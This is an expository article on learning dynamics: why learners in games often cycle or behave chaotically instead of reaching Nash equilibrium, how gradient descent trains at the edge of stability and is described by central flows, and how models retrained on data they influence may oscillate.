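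## Learning programs that play each other

The traders in the Santa Fe market came close to an equilibrium when they revised their rules slowly. Game theory lets researchers study whether learners do the same in a much larger class of situations. A game consists of players, a list of actions for each of them, and a table of each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

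A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions, while a pure strategy always chooses the same one. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to show heads half the time, because either could exploit an opponent who favoured one side. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

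The theorem doesn't explain how players would find a Nash equilibrium, and learning may not lead them to one. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a common defence of the concept, that "the players will eventually get there" by learning. This seems plausible because outside an equilibrium at least one player has something to gain, and a competent learner should discover it. But when one player improves, the best strategy for the others may change. Even the procedure for adjusting strategies that Nash's own proof starts from can cycle.

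### A game that spirals outwards

In matching pennies, let y be the amount by which the matcher's probability of playing heads exceeds one-half, and let x be the same quantity for the opponent. The matcher's expected winnings are 4xy dollars, so the matcher tries to raise the product xy and the opponent tries to lower it. The Nash equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

Suppose both players keep taking small steps in whichever direction helps them, given what the other is doing now. With steps of size 0.1, the rule is

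next x = x − 0.1y

next y = y + 0.1x.

If we square both lines and add them, the terms −0.2xy and +0.2xy cancel, and the new squared distance from the Nash equilibrium is 1.01 times the old one. After 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times the original. Each step is at right angles to the line from the Nash equilibrium to the players' current position, so they land just outside the circle they were on. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, farther out each time, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

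Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The details of the rule matter more than the step size, as the table shows. Its distances are multiples of the starting distance, calculated for a start with y = 0 and without the limits on probabilities.

| Rule | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
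| --- | --- | --- |
| Both players move at once | 1.64 | 145 |
| They take turns, x first | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Both move at once, using a forecast | 0.61 | 0.006 |

In the last row, each player forecasts the opponent's next value as twice the current value minus the previous one, and responds to that forecast. Such rules are called optimistic. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) note in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* that researchers have adapted standard learning rules so that they converge in zero-sum problems like this one. The adapted rules are used, for example, to train generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. Convergence here depends on the form of the game and on both players using such a rule.

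### Averages that settle while play does not

After 100 steps, the players in the first row are at a distance of 1.64 from the Nash equilibrium, but their average position over those steps is only about 0.26 from it. The average is closer because each step changes x by −0.1y, so the sum of the y values is only ten times the total fall in x. The same reasoning applies to the x values.

With steps of a fixed size, this doesn't last. After 1,000 steps, the spiral has grown so large that even the average is 1.4 away. Longer games therefore need smaller steps. If the players use steps of size 1/√T in a game of T rounds, they finish about 1.65 times as far away as they began, regardless of the game's length. But their average position is at most 2.65/√T away, so it converges as T grows. After 10,000 rounds, it is less than 0.03 away.

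The general result for zero-sum games uses a player's regret, which is what the best single strategy would have earned over the whole game minus what the player actually earned. Many common learning rules keep the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponents do.

Suppose that both players' average regret is at most some small number r, and that the matcher has won an average of w per round. No fixed strategy would have won the matcher more than w + r per round. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against a changing opponent as it would against the opponent's average strategy, so no strategy would win the matcher more than w + r per round against that average strategy. By the same argument, no strategy the opponent could play would hold the matcher's average strategy below w − r. If both players switched to their average strategies, neither could gain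 more than 2r per round by changing again, so the averages are close to a Nash equilibrium. The strategies they play in any particular round may still be far from one.

Their actual play is harder to describe. *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studied a large family of low-regret rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule keeps a running score of what each action would have earned so far. Actions with higher scores get higher probabilities, and a penalty term keeps the player from putting all the probability on the highest-scoring action too soon. In continuous time, a block of neighbouring scores keeps its volume as the players learn, whatever the game, so it can't shrink to a point inside the space. The same is true of a block of neighbouring states in a frictionless machine.

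Flokas and colleagues extended this argument to show that a Nash equilibrium attracts all nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that every player has a single best response to the others. Strict Nash equilibria are always pure, so the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies cannot attract all nearby play. They cite earlier proofs that almost all play in such zero-sum games circles the Nash equilibrium in continuous time and moves away from it when players take discrete steps.

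An overseer who recorded only long-run averages could therefore conclude that two programs were both playing heads half the time, when each was spending long periods on nearly all heads or nearly all tails. The average may be enough if the overseer cares about a casino's yearly takings, but not if they care about something that breaks when play reaches an extreme.

Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the joint record of play approaches a "coarse correlated equilibrium", in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Flokas and colleagues point out that in some two-player games, such a record can consist entirely of actions that are worse than another available action whatever the opponent does.

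### When players ignore each other's payoffs

These failures concern particular rules, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a very broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, since people can observe what others do more easily than why they do it. The proof assumes that strategies change smoothly, without randomness or memory beyond the current state, and that small deviations from the Nash equilibrium die away at a steady rate. It doesn't assume that players are trying to improve.

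In one example, three players have two actions each, and each player wants to differ from the next player around a circle. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 0.5. A slight change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A rule that always converges must stay at this new equilibrium, so player 1 must not move from 0.51 while the others are at 0.5.

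But player 1 ignores player 3's payoffs, so player 1 behaves the same way in the original game, staying at 0.51 instead of returning to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to all three players, so none of them corrects their own deviation. To first order, a small block of states around the Nash equilibrium therefore keeps its volume, whereas it would have to shrink if all nearby play converged at a steady rate.

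Hart and Mas-Colell list several ways around the result. Uncoupled rules can converge within special families of games, including zero-sum games, where players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. Some randomized rules stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly leave it. Uncoupled players can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which coordination must be either in the solution or in the process that finds it.

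### A game with a ring of Nash equilibria

Milionis and colleagues dropped the assumption that players ignore each other's payoffs and allowed rules that use complete information about the game. They still proved that, in one game, no rule converges in a strict sense. The game is below, with the row player's payoff first.

|  | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
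| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top–Left is a Nash equilibrium, but the column player can switch to Right without loss, and Top–Right is also a Nash equilibrium. From there the row player can switch to Centre, also without loss, and similar switches lead through Centre–Middle, Bottom–Middle and Bottom–Left back to Top–Left. The mixtures between neighbouring pairs are Nash equilibria too, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

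The proof assumes that the rule is deterministic and continuous, and that it stays still at every Nash equilibrium. It then supposes, for contradiction, that there is a continuous score that falls whenever the players are not at a Nash equilibrium and has the same value all the way round the ring. The rule would then carry the whole space of strategies into an arbitrarily thin region around the ring. But the space of strategies is solid and the region has a hole through it, which a continuous motion guided by such a score can't create.

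The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties that almost any small change to the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues answer this objection with a version of their result for approximate Nash equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. This result holds for a range of games around the original one. According to numerical results in an earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), it holds for any ε between 0 and 0.09. However, it assumes that a learning rule stops at every approximate Nash equilibrium, which a sensible rule might not do.

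The result also depends on the strict definition of convergence. A rule could pick one Nash equilibrium and move straight toward it from any starting point, so that play always ended at a Nash equilibrium, even in this game. This rule would not meet the strict definition, because some paths lead from beside one point of the ring to another point of it, and the score can't fall along a path that joins two points of equal value. The result doesn't apply to rules that use randomness. Even jumping to random strategies will eventually come as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long. Milionis and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to optimistic rules, which remember the previous round.

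### The cost of a single step

In games without such ties, the rule that moves players straight toward a chosen Nash equilibrium passes even the strict test. But players can follow this rule only if they already know where that equilibrium is.

Computer scientists classify the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium using PPAD, the class of search problems that a computer can quickly convert into finding such an equilibrium. No known method solves every problem in this class in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers doubt that one exists. They write this belief as P ≠ PPAD.

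In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) asked whether any rule could converge in every game and also be quick to compute at each step. They studied two families of rules that always converge in non-degenerate games. Rules in one family move the players straight toward a chosen Nash equilibrium. If a computer could quickly find the direction of even one step, it could search along that line for a Nash equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for this search, so computing one step is about as hard as solving the game.

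The rules in the other family divide the space of strategies into slices, each with its own Nash equilibrium, and blend the directions where slices meet. Because of this blending, a step from a random point almost never aims exactly at a Nash equilibrium unless the game has only one. Anyone who could compute the steps quickly could therefore quickly test whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, and most researchers believe no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even by using random choices.

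Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle affects every rule: if some rule converges in all games and each step is quick to compute, then P = PPAD. They have not proved this, because a rule might take exponentially many quick steps to converge, so its existence would not immediately give a fast way to solve games. They did prove a weaker result about rules that come with a score of the kind described above. If both the step and the score are quick to compute, then PPAD equals a smaller class, an outcome researchers also consider unlikely.

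They also showed that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture. In this style, a prover asks for the rule's next step from various points and tries to work out a Nash equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can give answers the prover could have computed alone, then describe a convergent rule that fits them all.

All these theorems have the same limitation for someone running learning programs. They concern guarantees for every game, or every game in some family, and a rule that fails in one game may still work well in most others.

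### How often learners fail to settle

Researchers have studied what happens in a typical game by filling payoff tables with random numbers and letting simulated players learn. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Galla and Farmer used a rule in which players score actions by their past payoffs, gradually forget old results and favour actions with high scores. Experimental economists have found that this rule reasonably approximates how people learn simple games.

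The outcome depended on how long the players remembered and on whether their interests agreed. With short memories and strongly opposed interests, they settled at a single point. With long memories and less strongly opposed interests, their play showed cycles and chaos. With long memories and interests that tended to agree, there were many stable equilibria, and the starting strategies determined which one the players reached. In the chaotic cases, total payoffs had quiet periods and sudden bursts, rather like prices in real markets.

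However, settling is not always success. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) reports that forgetting pushes players towards choosing all actions equally often. Players that forget fast enough will settle in any game, but at a point close to random choice, which may not be near a Nash equilibrium.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, measured how often learning can fail to reach equilibrium under a simpler rule. Two players take turns, and each chooses the best reply to the other's last action. Play always ends either at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a cycle. When each player had 30 actions and their payoffs were uncorrelated, 16 per cent of games had no cycles, 48 per cent had both cycles and pure Nash equilibria, and 36 per cent had only cycles. Cycles were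 more common in more competitive games. Even with only 10 actions each, just 2.7 per cent of games had no cycles when the correlation between the players' payoffs was −0.7.

Real learners rarely follow such a crude rule, so Pangallo and colleagues tested whether its cycles predict how six other rules behave, including the one Galla and Farmer used. They generated 1,000 games with 20 actions each and ran every rule from 100 different starting points in each game. They then grouped the games by their pattern of cycles and pure Nash equilibria. Groups with a larger share of cycles had more runs that failed to converge, with a weighted R-squared above 0.75 for every rule. The match was looser for individual games. Some rules converged to mixed Nash equilibria, which best replies can't reach, and some failed to converge in games without cycles.

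When the six rules failed to settle, they usually didn't follow the best-reply cycles either. Play was typically chaotic, often in so many dimensions that even a player with good statistical methods would struggle to forecast the opponent's moves. The players' expectations did not match the outcomes even on average. So play within such a game may be unpredictable, even though the share of games that fail to settle is fairly predictable.

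Under these rules, play is generally less likely to settle with more players. Sanders and colleagues found that the range of settings with a single stable outcome appears to shrink to nothing as the number of players grows. They relied mainly on an approximate calculation for games with very many actions, because writing down one game with 10 players and 10 actions each takes 100 billion numbers. In their three-player simulations, the probability of an action sometimes varied by a factor of 10²⁰. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so someone who watched only the early part could easily have misclassified them.

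Learning speed also affects whether the system converges, as it did in the Santa Fe market. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equally large groups of agents, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The system converges when both groups learn slowly, but the same game becomes unstable or chaotic when both speed up and keep the same ratio.

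Small changes in the rule can have the opposite effect. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) reviews proofs that players who move in a fixed order rarely find a pure Nash equilibrium in large random games, even if one exists. When the order is random and there are many players, they very probably find one. Players who accept any improvement, not only the best reply, also tend to succeed. These results suggest that some of the failure comes from rigid behaviour and not from the games themselves.

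### Games in which learners settle

Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that random games may be a poor guide to real ones, just as May's random ecosystems may be a poor guide to natural ones. If people have designed markets and auctions in ways that avoid cycles, the frequencies above don't apply to them, and someone would need to explain how the designs prevent cycles.

Learning does settle in some kinds of game. In a potential game, a single function rises by exactly as much as any player gains from changing their own action. Players who improve one at a time therefore all raise the same function, and with finitely many actions they must stop at a pure Nash equilibrium. The simplest example is a game in which everyone receives the same payoff. Karelas and colleagues compare random two-player games of this kind with random zero-sum games. When each player has n actions, the same-payoff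 games have on average n²/(2n − 1) pure Nash equilibria, or about five when n = 10, and best replies never cycle. The zero-sum games have on average (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, or about one equilibrium per 9,200 games when n = 10, so in nearly all of them players who alternate best replies must cycle.

Learners also tend to settle in coordination games, where players do best by matching each other, and in supermodular games, where an increase by one player gives the others more to gain from increasing too. They also tend to settle in dominance-solvable games, where players can repeatedly discard any action that is worse than another whatever the other players do, until each has one action left. A designer who can choose the payoffs may therefore be able to make convergence far more likely. But the learners may settle on a bad outcome, as when everyone adopts the worse of two technical standards because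 everyone else has.

### A weaker destination

Since play need not approach a Nash equilibrium, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose starting from the play and studying what it does approach. They use a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978. To explain it, they imagine that Alice simulates a system on a computer and Bob chooses the rounding error at every step. A state is "chain recurrent" if Bob can always bring Alice's simulation back to it, however small the errors he is allowed. Chain recurrent states include equilibria, every state on a cycle, and states on paths that come very close to where they began without ever exactly returning.

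Conley's theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule on a space that is bounded and includes its edges, as the space of mixed strategies does. Under any such rule, the system always approaches the set of chain recurrent states, and a score falls until the system reaches that set. In this weak sense, every such system ends up cycling. The theorem needs no assumptions about payoffs or what each player knows, but the rule and the space of states must stay fixed, so it does not cover open-ended change.

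How much this predicts varies a lot from game to game. Papadimitriou and Piliouras worked out the set for the replicator dynamic, a standard rule in which an action becomes more likely in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. In potential games, only the equilibria of the dynamic are chain recurrent, so the prediction is as precise as anyone could expect. In zero-sum games with a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, all combinations of strategies are chain recurrent, so the theorem rules out nothing, though the time average is still predictable. In matching pennies, for example, the players circle the Nash equilibrium, and Bob can nudge them from any circle to any other.

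The chain recurrent set can also make a system seem to move more than it does. In an example of Conley's, every point on the edge of a square is an equilibrium, and every point inside moves straight down until it reaches the edge, where it stops. The whole square is still chain recurrent, because tiny hops along the edge can take the system back up.

A practical forecast needs more detail. *α-Rank*, a method for comparing AI agents by how they fare against one another, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a solution concept based on Conley's work. Biggar and colleagues want the forecast to list the attractors of the replicator dynamic and the probability of ending in each one, given what is known about where the players start. An observer would then know which patterns of play to expect, even if the players never stop changing. They conjecture that a computer could find the attractors quickly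 in any game, but there has been only partial progress towards a proof.

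## Training a neural network: unstable steps on a predictable path

Learners in a game may never settle, because each one keeps changing the problem that the others face. A single neural network that learns from a fixed set of examples often follows a chaotic path even without an opponent. In many cases, however, a fairly simple equation predicts the average of that path.

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training examples. To train the network, a computer repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the loss.

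The simplest update rule for this is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

next weights = weights − η × gradient.

The number η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A long step works well only if the slope of the loss stays much the same along the way. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, and it differs from one direction to another. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)

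### The critical sharpness

Suppose a network has only one weight, x is its distance from the best value, and the loss is ½Sx². The sharpness is then S and the gradient is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 190, the multiplier is −0.9. Each step takes the weight past the best value but leaves it closer than before, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.5 per cent of its original size. At a sharpness of 210 the multiplier is −1.1, and the error grows to 117 times its original size in 50 steps. The critical sharpness, above which the error grows, is 2/η, or 200 in this example. The equilibrium of the logistic rule lost its stability in the same way, when its multiplier passed −1.

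A real network's loss has a more complicated shape, but a bowl of this kind approximates it close to any point. Traditional theory therefore suggested that gradient descent works only if the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues tested this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). The sharpness usually rose during training until it crossed the threshold, then hovered around 2/η while the loss kept falling over the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability. The weights neither diverged nor jumped to a flatter region and stayed there. When they lowered the learning rate partway through a run, which raises the threshold, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

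*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail one training run of a vision transformer, a type of network for images, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The learning rate was 0.01, and the sharpness reached 200 near step 2,900. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, farther each time, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the swings shrank and the loss came back down. The sharpness rose again and the process repeated. By about step 3,600, the curvature in a second direction had also reached 200, and from then on the weights swung along both directions at once.

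### A feedback that nobody designed

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the sudden drop in sharpness in 2023. The reason is easiest to see in a loss with two weights, simplified here from an example in Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. Picture a valley whose floor slopes downwards and whose walls get steeper on the way down. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, and let the loss be

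½yx² − 100y.

The curvature across the valley is y, so moving down the valley increases it. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent follows the rule

next x = (1 − 0.01y) × x

next y = y + 1 − x²/200.

On the valley floor, where x is zero, y rises by 1 at each step. High on either wall, the loss also falls if the weights move back to where the walls are less steep. This effect grows with the square of x and outweighs the slope of the floor once x is more than about 14 in either direction. The table starts at the critical curvature with a small swing.

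| Step | Size of the swing (x, ignoring its sign) | Curvature across the valley (y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 200.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 208.4 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 210.9 |
| 26 | 29.7 | 197.3 |
| 30 | 21.7 | 186.0 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 187.9 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 197.5 |

While the curvature is above 200, the swing grows, and a large swing pushes the curvature down. Below 200 the swing shrinks, which lets the curvature rise until it passes 200 again at step 53. This is delayed negative feedback, as with the orders in the beer game. The swing takes time to grow, so the curvature overshoots to 212 before it starts to fall.

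The update rule has no term for sharpness. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) argues that gradient descent succeeds because it keeps the curvature small, and that the traditional theory is wrong to assume the curvature must be small already. He thinks this feedback is a general property of gradient descent, and that the steady rise in sharpness distinguishes neural networks.

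### Giving up the exact path

When one direction is at the edge of stability, the cycles are fairly regular but very sensitive to the starting conditions. When several are, the swings affect one another and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and Damian's group looked for an equation for the time average of the weights over a short stretch of training, rather than trying to predict the motion itself, and called the equation's solution the central flow.

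For a single sharp direction, the derivation starts by writing the weights as an average position plus a swing of size x. The gradient at the actual weights then has approximately three parts:

- the gradient at the average position
- a part proportional to x, which points along the sharpest direction
- ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness.

Over many steps x is positive about as often as it is negative, so the second part averages to zero. The third doesn't, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², L the loss and S the sharpness, the average position follows the rule

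rate of change of w = −η × (∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where w stands for all the weights and ∇ for a gradient. The weights move as if training penalised sharpness, and larger swings make the penalty stronger.

The size of σ² is still unknown at this stage. Cohen and colleagues work it out from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value makes the penalty cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise:

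σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S) / (∇S · ∇S).

In the valley, this formula gives a σ² of 200, and x² averages 198 over the first 53 steps of the simulation. The two agree because the curvature gains 1 from the slope and loses x²/200 at every step, and it ends the cycle almost where it began, so the losses must average about 1. Someone who knew only that the curvature kept returning to 200 could have predicted the average size of the swings without following any of them.

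The central flow stops in this valley because the only way to reduce the loss further leads to higher curvature. A network with many weights can usually move in other directions. The flow removes the part of each step that would raise the sharpness above 2/η and follows the rest. When several directions have reached the threshold, σ² is replaced by a matrix that describes how far the weights swing in each direction and how the swings are related. Three similar conditions again determine this matrix uniquely.

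### Comparison with real runs

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights, using six kinds of network (three for images and three for sequences) and two loss functions. The distance between the two sets of weights generally stayed small. The usual approximation, which treats the steps as infinitely small, stayed close to gradient descent only until the sharpness reached the threshold. In one stretch of the vision transformer's run, three directions were at the edge of stability. The swings along each looked erratic, but the central flow accurately predicted their average squared size.

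They also studied two optimisers (update rules for training) that adjust their own step sizes. One, RMSProp, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large. Damian (2026), in the talk *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, describes the feedback during one spike in the loss. Small gradients lead to longer steps, which eventually make training unstable. The weights start to swing, which reduces the curvature and produces large gradients. The large gradients shorten the steps, and the swings die down.

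The central flow for RMSProp was a little less accurate than the one for gradient descent, but it showed that the penalty on curvature, which slows training in plain gradient descent, unexpectedly speeds it up in RMSProp. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the RMSProp flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp has to take shorter steps, and training became slower.

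The central flow also separates two things that an ordinary loss curve mixes together. If the learning rate is η, then approximately

average loss = loss along the central flow + (total variance of the swings)/η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, swings with a total variance of 0.0001 add 0.01 to the loss. Cohen and colleagues prove from the flow's equation that the first term never rises. This term therefore tracks progress that jumps in the recorded loss can hide. Calculating the flow takes too much computation for a large network, but an engineer can estimate the first term by averaging the weights over recent steps and measuring the loss at that average.

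### Limits of the theory

The central flow is derived informally and supported mainly by experiments. Rigorous results exist for simpler cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, for example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves this way, and explained rigorously why it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

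The approximation becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. It can also fail for networks with abrupt changes of slope, such as those using the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Large spikes in the gradient can also make it inaccurate. At very high learning rates, a real run sometimes diverges partway through training, which never happens in the central flow. Forecasting the average therefore does not guarantee that the weights will stay within any limits.

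Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness tends to rise. The central flow takes the shape of the loss as given and predicts what gradient descent will do on it. If the sharpness never reaches the threshold, the flow is the same as the usual approximation.

The largest practical limitation of these experiments is that they used full-batch training, which calculates every gradient from all the training examples. Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, because this takes much less computation. The randomness makes the weights fluctuate even without instability, and Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether any equation without randomness could describe the weights' average path.

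### Extensions in 2026

Berthier identifies conditions under which the central flow should be the exact limit of gradient descent. He considers a narrow valley with a gentle slope along its floor, where a small number ε measures how gentle the slope is. The weights then move on three timescales. They swing across the valley at every step, the swings and the sharpness go through a cycle in roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, the three timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow describes only the drift. Berthier's method is standard in applied mathematics but does not prove the results, which he presents as conjectures with strong support.

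His analysis also explains why training often fails to settle even around the central flow. When one direction is at the edge of stability, swings of a certain constant size exactly balance the rise in sharpness, and in experiments the cycles gradually die down towards that size. With two or more directions, there is usually no such balance. Suppose that keeping the sharpness in check requires swings a and b, in two directions, for which a² and b² both average 1 and ab averages 0. Constant swings cannot do this, because if a² and b² are both 1, ab must be either 1 or −1. The swings have to keep changing so that ab is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The sharpness cycles therefore have no equilibrium to approach, even though the averages they must produce are fixed.

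Berthier also constructed a case in which the central flow's prediction fails. If nothing disturbs the weights from the valley floor, the swing becomes so small before the sharpness reaches 2/η that it takes a long time to grow afterwards. Meanwhile the sharpness rises far above this threshold, and in his example the eventual correction was so large that the weights diverged. He suspects that real training avoids this because small disturbances, including rounding errors, keep the swing from disappearing.

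Other researchers have tried to predict the cycles as well as the drift. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, describes training with three linked equations, for the centre of the swing, its direction and its size. The third is the simplest:

rate of change of swing size = (sharpness − 2/η) × swing size.

Because the swing takes time to respond, Edge Flow reproduces the overshoot in sharpness and the spikes in loss when a run first reaches the edge of stability. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η and reproduces neither. Edge Flow also takes less computation than the central flow, and its coarsest version takes about three times as much as gradient descent. In tests on a small network, making the swing slightly larger before the run reached the edge reduced the overshoot and the spike. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction could make large training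 runs more stable, but hasn't tested this at scale.

*Rod Flow* (2026), by Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi, treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. Marion found that the original version did not reproduce the feedback at the start of the edge of stability. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), also by Regis and Chewi, corrects an error in that version and shows that rod flow averages out only the swings from step to step. Averaging it again over the sharpness cycles gives the central flow. The paper also derives central flows for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next. These include Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, which the original theory did not cover.

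Research on random batches has made less progress. Cohen reports 2026 work by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis in which the same feedback operates but holds the sharpness below 2/η. The random fluctuations penalise curvature before the sharpness reaches that threshold, so it stops rising sooner. This suggests that the mechanism carries over to ordinary training, but the work does not yet provide a central flow for such training. Marion also leaves random batches to future work.

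### What a loss curve leaves out

A trained network's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the average path is known. The loss is an average over many examples, so networks with the same loss can make different mistakes. Suppose two networks each answer 990 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. One network's ten mistakes are unrelated, while the other's all concern drug doses for children. The two could still have identical losses and loss curves. The loss also does not measure how a network will answer questions unlike any in the training examples.

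The central flow contains more information than the loss curve because it predicts the network's weights. In the experiments, the outputs of a network trained by the flow generally matched those of the network trained by gradient descent, although on individual examples the real network's output often fluctuated from step to step while the flow's changed steadily. But the equation alone doesn't show how the trained network will behave. To find out, someone would have to calculate the whole flow, which takes more computation than the original training, and then test the resulting network.

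Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which shows that the learning rate controls the strength of the penalty on sharpness but not how that penalty affects what the network learns. The time averages in zero-sum games had a similar limitation, since they could be steady while the players' behaviour kept changing. Here, too, the prediction depends on a fixed loss and fixed training examples, so it would need revising if the network's outputs changed the data used to retrain it.

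## Models retrained on data they have changed

Suppose a bank uses a model to forecast which loan applicants will default, and charges the riskier ones more interest. The higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Other forecasts can become wrong because people act on them. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a navigation app recommends the fastest route, and so many drivers may take it that it becomes congested.

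Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea by letting the data distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after people have responded to the model. Changing θ therefore changes the examples as well as the loss on them, whereas in ordinary training the examples are fixed.

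The usual remedy is repeated retraining. The operator collects data while one model is in use, finds the model that would have had the lowest average loss on those data, deploys it, and starts again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Such a model is an equilibrium of the retraining procedure.

### An example with one number

Suppose the outcome averages 10 + e × forecast, and each retraining sets the forecast to the last average outcome. For the bank, the outcome might be defaults per 100 loans, with 10 defaults if it forecast none and charged its lowest rate, and e more for each default it forecast. For a road, the outcome might be minutes of delay, and e would be negative because drivers stay away when they expect a jam. At equilibrium, the forecast equals the average outcome it produces, which is 10/(1 − e).

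In the table, a "full" update moves the forecast all the way to the last average and a "half" update moves it halfway.

| e | Update | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | full | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 19.69 |
| −1 | full | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| −1.2 | full | 0 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.88 | 15.86 | −9.03 |
| −1.2 | half | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
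| 1.2 | full | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |
| 1.2 | half | 0 | 5 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 30.5 | 38.6 |

At e = 0.5, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from the equilibrium of 20. At e = −1, the forecast alternates between 0 and 10 forever, and only its time average equals the equilibrium of 5. At e = −1.2, the swings grow, although an equilibrium exists at about 4.55. If the outcome can't fall below zero, as is true of delays, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 10 here too. The ban on negative orders limited the swings in the beer game in a similar way.

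With half updates, the forecasts in the same example settle almost at once, because each retraining multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −0.1 instead of −1.2. Whether the forecasts settle therefore depends on the update rule as well as on how people respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related method that improves convergence by combining the results of several earlier training rounds.

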